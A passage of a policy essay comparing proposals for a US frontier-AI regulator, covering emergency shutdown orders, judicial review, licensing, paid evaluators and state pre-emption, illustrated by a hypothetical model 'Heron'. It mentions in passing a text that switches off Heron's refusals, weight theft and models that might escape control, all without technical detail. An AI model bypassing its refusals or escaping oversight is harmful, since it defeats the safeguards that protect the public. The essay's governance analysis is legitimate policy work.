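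OSHA and the commission disagreed for two decades over whose reading of OSHA's standards should prevail. In one case, OSHA cited a steel company because 28 workers' respirators had failed a fit test. The commission cancelled the citation because it read the standard as requiring only that the company train its workers to use respirators. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), holding unanimously that courts should follow the Labor Secretary's reading if it is reasonable, because the Secretary writes the standards and sees far more workplaces than the commission does. The commission's job is to find the facts and check that the reading is reasonable.

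(In 2019 the Court narrowed this kind of deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary way of interpreting them.)

An AI tribunal would face the same question early. If a standard required developers to make "reasonable efforts" to draw out a model's abilities, the agency might expect Larkfield to retrain Heron for the test, while the tribunal thought clever prompting was enough. Larkfield would not know which reading to follow. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law whose reading prevails.

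### An appeals body that cannot decide

The review commission needs two commissioners to decide cases. By March 2025 it had gone nearly two years without that many, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). The last commissioner left that April, when her term expired, and nobody replaced her until Jonathan Snare joined in November. National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explains that his arrival did not restore the commission's power to decide cases.

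| Year to September | Appeals resolved | Pending at year end | Average age of pending cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 20 | 12 months |
| 2024 | 0 | 32 | 16 months |
| 2025 | 1 (a settlement) | 33 | 26 months |

The number of cases pending before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) had reached 36 by the end of July 2026, and the commission resolved none that month, according to its *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026). The first case listed in its docket report for 30 June had been waiting since October 2021.

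The breakdown affected only a small share of disputes, because the commission's judges went on working. But a single commissioner can order the review of a case without being able to decide it alone, and OSHRC (2026) announced another such review on 30 September. Vacancies therefore favour the employer, because, as Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reports, the employer doesn't have to pay the fine or correct the hazard until the commission rules.

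The separate commission for mine safety has the same weakness. In May 2026 the Trump administration dismissed one of its members, and Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) warned that the commission would lose its quorum in August, when two other members' terms ended. An AI law could keep cases from stalling without a quorum by making the hearing judge's decision final if the tribunal has not ruled within, say, 60 days.

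The research institute, NIOSH, nearly collapsed. Layoffs in 2025 affected about 90% of its staff, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* (2026). Nobody else could easily take over its work, because it carries out or funds most American research on workplace health and safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026). The government revoked the layoff notices in January 2026, allowing most of the staff to return, and Congress then gave the institute $366.8 million for the year.

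Some of the staff had returned much earlier. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore the miners' health programme, which provides the lung disease screening that the mine safety law requires, according to ASSP's *NIOSH reinstatements a critical step forward for worker safety*. The judge could enforce this duty because it was specific and written into a statute, and a court could likewise enforce a statutory duty on CAISI to publish its test results.

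### A dangerous model on a Tuesday night

Appeals that take years are no use in an emergency. Suppose that one evening officials see the text that switches off Heron's refusals, and they think there is a 20% chance that attackers will use it to do serious damage. A judge could review an order to stop Heron before the order takes effect, within days afterwards, or whenever somebody sues.

Police normally need a judge's warrant before they search a home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court similarly approves the monitoring of suspected foreign spies in advance. But in an emergency, Congress lets the attorney general authorise surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. Regulators probably can't always wait for a judge before acting against a dangerous AI model either.

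Many safety laws therefore require a review soon after the action. Under a 1977 law on surface mining, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the mine to stop immediately. The order expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing near the site. The Supreme Court upheld these orders in 1981 because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. ARI's 72-hour rule applies the same idea to AI, with a shorter limit and review by a court instead of an agency.

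Under ordinary later review, an order stays in force until someone sues and wins, or persuades a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Anthropic's models were off for 18 days in June 2026 under an order of this kind. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual right to have a court review an agency's reasons, so a challenger is largely limited to arguing that the government exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

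| When a judge reviews the order | Heron tonight | Who has to go to court | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it takes effect | Stays on | The government | Heron stays on |
| Within days | Goes off | The government | Heron comes back |
| After a lawsuit | Goes off | Larkfield or a customer | Heron stays off |

A simple calculation helps choose between the first two. Suppose a judge needs three days, and let *D* be the daily harm if Heron is dangerous and stays on, and *C* the daily harm from switching it off needlessly. The expected harm is 0.2 × 3*D* from waiting for the judge and 0.8 × 3*C* from acting first, so acting first is better if *D* is more than four times *C*. The three days cancel out, so a quicker court reduces the expected harm of either choice without changing which is better. A shutdown that deprived hospitals of Heron's help against other attackers would raise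 *C*.

The main argument for quick automatic review over a lawsuit is that the developer does not have to start it. Anthropic did not sue over the June order, and AT&T and Verizon told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". If the government has to go to court within 72 hours, a judge will examine the order even when the developer is afraid to complain.

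The Center for American Progress favours a similar arrangement, with a temporary power to restrict a model alongside mandatory disclosures, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

### Secrets and technical evidence

The government may say its evidence against Heron is secret. A judge can read it in private, but then hears only one side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. Since 2015 that court has been able to appoint outside advisers on law or technology, who can question the government's account.

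Citing national security, President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms it had bought near a naval site. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not to see the classified evidence. By that standard, a letter that gave Larkfield no details of the danger would be hard to defend.

The government would have little reason to keep the bypass secret from Larkfield, because the company needs to understand it to repair Heron. The government is more likely to withhold who is using the bypass and how it knows. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge that evidence on Larkfield's behalf.

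Few judges could decide in three days how dangerous Heron is, but a judge could answer narrower questions: whether anyone has reproduced the bypass, whether the result crosses a published threshold, and whether a smaller restriction would work. A judge reviewing the June letter would have had little basis for a decision. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

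Federal judges can also appoint their own experts. CAISI's staff would be well qualified, but they work for the Commerce Secretary, whose order would be in dispute. A tester outside the Commerce Department would therefore be more useful to the court.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

Courts may strike down a licensing law that they think restricts speech, even if its procedures are good. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not the models' weights, which only computers read. The distinction comes from a dispute in the 1990s over whether Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. Courts sided with Bernstein on the human-readable version of the program, but the case never produced binding precedent.

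Whether the Constitution protects a model's answers is more contentious. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which the law protects people who use a model to express themselves but gives the model no rights.

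In Heron's case, the government's best reply is that it objects to the model's hacking, not to any idea the model expresses. But switching Heron off would also stop it from helping people write essays, so an order that disabled only its hacking ability would be easier to defend.

Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing that has enough procedural safeguards. The classic list of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must go to court and prove its case, can hold up the film only briefly before the ruling, and must get a prompt decision. ARI's rule for emergency orders comes close to meeting these conditions, but the June order did not. The Supreme Court has required less of permits unrelated to content, so a licence based only on attack skills might need fewer safeguards.

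Mark and Scher think making AI research secret would be much harder to justify than licensing models. Courts would presume a ban on publishing research unconstitutional unless publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Laws that only require disclosure are also open to legal challenge. xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to LawAI, a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal. Lawfare notes that the disclosure rules in laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can face the same kind of challenge.

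Mark and Scher consider due process a smaller obstacle, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An applicant has a weak claim to a licence, while a company that already holds one can usually demand notice and a hearing before losing it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip the advance notice when public safety requires it. Congress could therefore give Larkfield a firm right to keep Heron's approval and still allow an official to suspend that approval overnight.

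Mark and Scher expect more trouble from ordinary administrative law. Courts now want clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic importance. Even with that authority, an agency may take longer to write a rule than developers take to build the next model.

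## Proposals for a US regulator compared

Most of the plans for a federal regulator of frontier models date from June and July 2026, and several come from companies the regulator would oversee. OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would let a developer release a model if CAISI ran out of time to test it. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the emergency order against its models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, calls for a similar standards body, which would also oversee Google DeepMind, the company he runs.

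Other plans come from outside the industry. Thomas designed a self-regulatory organisation, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy designed a scheme that separates three parts of evaluation. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes turning the government's testing institute into a licensing agency in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. In July, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill grew out of an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act.

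In the table, an asterisk marks a plan from a company that the regulator would oversee, or from that company's chief executive. "Blank" means the plan doesn't assign the job to anyone.

| Plan | Tests models | Sets standards | Can block a release | Acts in an emergency | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI* | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | CAISI | Nobody | Blank | Blank |
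| Anthropic* | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer, for its own framework; an agency may add guidance | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The agency, subject to a court | A court |
| Google* | The developer; later, outside auditors too | The FARO, under a federal agency's veto | Unclear | Blank | Blank |
| Hassabis* | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The standards body | The standards body, after a voluntary period | Blank | Blank |
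| Thomas | The private body and its government supervisor | The private body, with the supervisor's approval | The private body | The supervisor | The body's board, then the supervisor, then a court |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | A body with no industry money | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and licensed private verifiers | A Commerce Department under secretary | Nobody, except by emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, then a court |
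| ControlAI | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator's security board | Blank |

All eight plans specify who would test models. Four give nobody the power to act in an emergency, and five have no appeals process, even though the events of June made both gaps obvious.

### A gate that cannot close

OpenAI proposes giving CAISI a statute, more money, competitive pay and a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes, and the developer would decide how to respond.

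OpenAI argues that good testing needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to protect the practice of releasing a model in stages and improving it as people use it. It would put some pressure on developers by requiring them to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. Some government agencies have a similar duty to respond publicly to advice, but developers, unlike those agencies, are companies selling a product.

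Developers would benefit from an underfunded tester because they could release models whose tests were unfinished. Khan, who reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, doubts that the government needs the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI wants CAISI to certify. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently.

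The blueprint's restriction on government use has more force. Federal agencies could not run a frontier model on their own systems unless it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to let CAISI finish its evaluation. But the restriction is on unevaluated models, and it would not clearly apply to a model that was evaluated and did badly.

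### An agency that has to wait for a violation

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's risk report and could criticise anything in it without disclosing confidential information.

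For the power to block, Anthropic offers a menu of options. In the most restrained version, the agency could act only if one of four things had happened:

- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

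The agency would then ask a court for a fine, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. An emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, much as under ARI's 72-hour rule.

This would make it hard for an official with a grudge against Larkfield to stop Heron, because the official would first need a finding from someone else. But the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If an intelligence service knew of a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency would have no violation to take to court. Governments argued for their own testing institutes partly because they hold this kind of knowledge, so this version gives up one of the main advantages of involving a government. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models improve, which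 is reasonable if Congress can be relied on to do so in time.

### Rules written by the industry they bind

Congress has used self-regulatory organisations with compulsory membership for brokers, futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. For AI, their main attraction is that they could hire experts. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which a private body could afford but Congress would not let a civil servant earn.

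Google's plan would start with each developer writing and publishing its own safety framework. Once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed it. The developer could address the auditor's criticisms before the report was final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. Larkfield could therefore break its own framework without the public learning of it, and in the early years nobody outside the company would judge whether the framework was good enough. Google expects audits against common standards once the FARO has adopted some.

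Hassabis would go further. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The standards body would revise its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

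The obvious objection is that companies would help write the rules that bind them. A large developer might want weak rules, or strict ones that only its rivals would find expensive. Thomas answers this in the most detail. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each getting a seat. The government supervisor, not the private body, would decide which companies the rules cover. If the private body delayed, the supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate.

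One of Thomas's safeguards would require a new independent member to win majorities of both the industry members and the independent members. Thomas wants governors whom companies respect, but this rule would also let the companies keep out a capable critic. Nguyen and colleagues report a related concern that shifting conflicts of interest among FINRA's public members might gradually pull its board away from the public's priorities.

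The supervisor would be created by splitting CAISI. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form a new body in the Commerce Department. Work on technical standards, foreign models and international cooperation would stay at NIST. Thomas accepts that the department tends to favour industry, but sees drawbacks in every alternative. The Securities and Exchange Commission knows how to supervise private regulators but not how to test a model for biological dangers, and a new agency could take years to set up.

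Courts do not let a private body make binding law on its own, so the supervisor would have to approve every rule. Some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules. This weakens the protection from the president that Thomas hopes to gain after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could dismiss a supervisor who refused to rewrite the private body's rules. Thomas would limit such rewriting by requiring public comment, published reasons and court review.

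Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same high pay, industry funding and freedom from slow procedures. The case for a private body is that Congress has repeatedly given private regulators these advantages but has never given all of them to a public one.

### Private verifiers and a powerful secretary

The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of AI security. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license independent verification organisations, private firms that assess developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one of these firms.

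LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the usual argument for private verifiers before criticising them. The argument is that officials understand AI models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. It holds that private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their methods current.

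A verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, a decision ARI would never let the government delegate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory can measure that, so the verifier would have to decide how many lives are worth risking for a useful product. Voters could not hold anyone at the firm responsible for that decision.

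At least every six months, the verifier would report to Larkfield and the under secretary at the same time, making it harder for Larkfield to bargain over the wording before the under secretary sees it. Larkfield would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting them, although the under secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

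Only the Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power to restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement.

Several provisions would correct faults in the June order. Any future order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would be enough. Congress would get a copy within three days. No other official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

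Other provisions are weaker than they look. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which the developer could appeal only to the Secretary who issued it. Until the Secretary replaced it with a final order, courts could review it only on constitutional questions. Anthropic's models were off for 18 days in June, so under this bill the whole shutdown could have ended before a judge examined the evidence. The ban on other routes covers only actions that rest substantially on an imminent catastrophe, so a Secretary who gave another national security reason could argue that export law still applied.

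### Who should pay the evaluator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would choose and pay its own verifier. LawAI objects that a verifier has little reason to be strict with a client who can hire somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues compare such verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Letting a developer choose its evaluator is a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that three firms would each miss a danger in Heron 20% of the time, independently of one another. If an official picks a firm at random, the danger goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If Larkfield can find out in advance which firm would give the most favourable result and hire it, the danger goes unnoticed whenever at least one of the three would miss it, which happens about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Larkfield usually could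 not learn that much in advance, but it could study each firm's methods and earlier reports.

The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the fault and recommended a suitable repair. The bill would also require GAO to report annually on the verifiers' independence. But it would shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where somebody can prove wilful misconduct. That may be necessary to persuade any firm to take the work, but it gives verifiers one less reason to be careful.

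Other plans change the flow of money:

| Arrangement | Who proposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a common fund, and an agency assigns highly rated evaluators at random | Anthropic, as an option | Somebody has to rate the evaluators fairly |
| Companies that supply computing power pay a levy | Thomas | The largest suppliers may also develop AI |
| Industry pays for shared test equipment, but not for writing safety specifications | Nguyen and colleagues | The specifications need another reliable source of money |
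| Developers must buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital | LawAI | A catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay |

Nguyen and colleagues divide the funding most carefully. They would have institutions with a public purpose run the tests, and they suggest pairing a research body experienced in classified work, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

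This plan would protect testers from those they test better than the FRONTIER Act would, but it gives nobody the job of acting on a finding. It would also need experts for three separate functions at once, though it describes talent as the scarcest resource.

Randomly assigning verifiers to developers, which Anthropic mentions, seems the easiest way to improve the FRONTIER Act. Developers could still pay for verification, and Congress would only have to stop them from choosing their own verifiers.

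### One agency with every power

ControlAI would move the testing institute out of the Commerce Department and make it a regulator that charges its own fees. A developer would need a licence before training a model above a certain size. Large data centres and companies building products on a licensed model would need their own licences. The agency would also set safety standards and enforce bans on dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to improve other AI. A security board within the agency would define thresholds for licences and could order a shutdown.

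The reason for combining so much is to control training. A test just before release comes too late if the danger is that a model might escape or help build a more powerful successor inside the company. Most of the other plans focus on release and what follows, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also stop development.

Under ControlAI's plan, officials would investigate the consequences of their own approvals, as they do at the aviation regulator. ControlAI hoped that commissioners from both parties, serving staggered terms, would limit abuse. Since *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the commissioners from the other party, leaving one person in control of every decision from the training licence to the shutdown. The plan has no appeals body to correct those decisions.

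Rasser also wants a single agency created by statute, but for reviewing security risks, with a new legal power to impose remedies in proportion to the danger. Rasser expects the objection that industry would capture the agency or politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the June shutdown was already open to both dangers, so the agency should be compared with that improvised process, not with an ideal agency. This is a good reason to create some institution, but it does not show that the agency that checks a claim like Amazon's should also impose the remedy.

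The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, objected that the ban would cover existing systems. A statutory ban would take the hardest policy choice away from officials, but someone would still have to test Heron for forbidden traits. If the same department ran the tests and enforced the ban, a disputed result could put a company out of business, so the case for an outside check would be stronger than under a licensing law.

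### Two days before release

Suppose Larkfield plans to release a new version of Heron on a Thursday. Two days before, testers find that it can guide a beginner through a difficult stage of making a dangerous virus. Larkfield replies that textbooks contain the same guidance and refuses to delay the release.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI tells Larkfield to strengthen the safeguards, and Larkfield releases Heron on Thursday anyway. Larkfield must publish CAISI's finding and its own response, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Customers may stay away, and victims could sue if Heron caused harm. The blueprint includes no emergency power, so an official who thought this was not enough might turn to export law, as Lutnick did. If CAISI can test models but not block them, officials could therefore end up blocking them in a more arbitrary way than through the veto OpenAI wanted to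 avoid.

Under Thomas's design, Heron has to pass a set of safety tests before release. If the virus test is among them, Heron stays off the market while Larkfield argues its case, first in talks aimed at a repair and, if those fail, in a formal hearing with three levels of appeal. Thomas expects formal cases to be rare. But if the testers are wrong, contesting the result could take Larkfield months, so it would probably accept an unnecessary repair instead.

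The result changes if the testers found the danger outside the official tests, because Heron would then have passed them. The private body would need a new rule and the supervisor's approval for it, which would probably take more than two days. The supervisor might suspend the model after its release, but Thomas reserves that power for major violations, and Larkfield would have broken no rule.

The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. If the verifier used all 72 hours, the warning would arrive on Friday, a day after the release. A conscientious verifier would call on Tuesday night, and the Secretary could then issue a provisional order that took effect at once. Larkfield would get a chance to respond first unless the Secretary decided in writing that the danger was too urgent to wait.

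| Design | What happens on Thursday | What could change that | First review by someone outside the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Heron goes on sale | Larkfield changes its mind | None, unless somebody sues |
| Thomas | Heron stays off the market if it failed an official test | A repair, or a successful appeal | The government supervisor, on appeal from the private board |
| FRONTIER Act | Heron goes on sale unless the Secretary acts | A provisional order | A court, after a final order |

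The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with Larkfield's defence. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The dispute therefore depends on whether beginners do better with Heron than with the textbooks, which testers can determine. The under secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce the finding, which nobody is known to have done in June before Lutnick signed. However, the Secretary could act without waiting for the result and would not have to follow it.

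A combination would handle the case better than any of the three alone. The Secretary could hold Heron back on the Tuesday, a different laboratory could repeat the test within days, and a court could then decide whether the order should continue. The FRONTIER Act contains the first step and permits the second. It lacks the early court hearing, which Anthropic's plan includes as an option.

### What happens to state law

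A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Developers want pre-emption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, then override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues against overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one it proposes. Even then, Anthropic would limit pre-emption to specific tasks, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and leave states free to legislate on everything else.

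The dispute over preempting state laws hurt the Great American AI Act more than any argument about who should test models. The draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reports that most Democrats thought the clause was too broad, and that this left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the industry's complaints about the audits.

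The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and consumers. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law, so they could enforce it even if the Justice Department did not.

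The bill would improve on current law for a theft like that of Heron's weights. Larkfield would have to report the theft to the under secretary within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California and New York now require no report until there is harm. But if Congress later weakened the federal rule, New York could no longer require such reports itself.

Timing is a greater worry. Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan, Congress might pre-empt state laws before the federal system worked. The FRONTIER Act runs the same risk because it does not delay pre-emption. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until about the end of June to set up a way to report incidents, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first one with room for a client was licensed,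 so that duty would never begin if no firm qualified.

Lawyers could argue that existing state duties are not "new" and so still apply in the meantime. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until developers have to comply with its federal replacement.

### Where the plans stand in December 2026

None of these plans is law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

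The AI Security and Innovation Act, a smaller bill that the House Science Committee took up in late June, might do more for CAISI in the short run. It would write CAISI's present work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, but a House rule kept members from adding more than $20 million to the smaller bill. With $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget.

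The White House came closest to adopting the plan for a self-regulatory organisation. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted such a body operating by the end of the year. The White House has not announced a decision on the proposal, and in the autumn it chose a voluntary accord and a task force instead.

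Thomas suggests a way to start without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust lawsuits while they wrote common tests. CAISI would approve the tests, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. A later president could easily drop the arrangement.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
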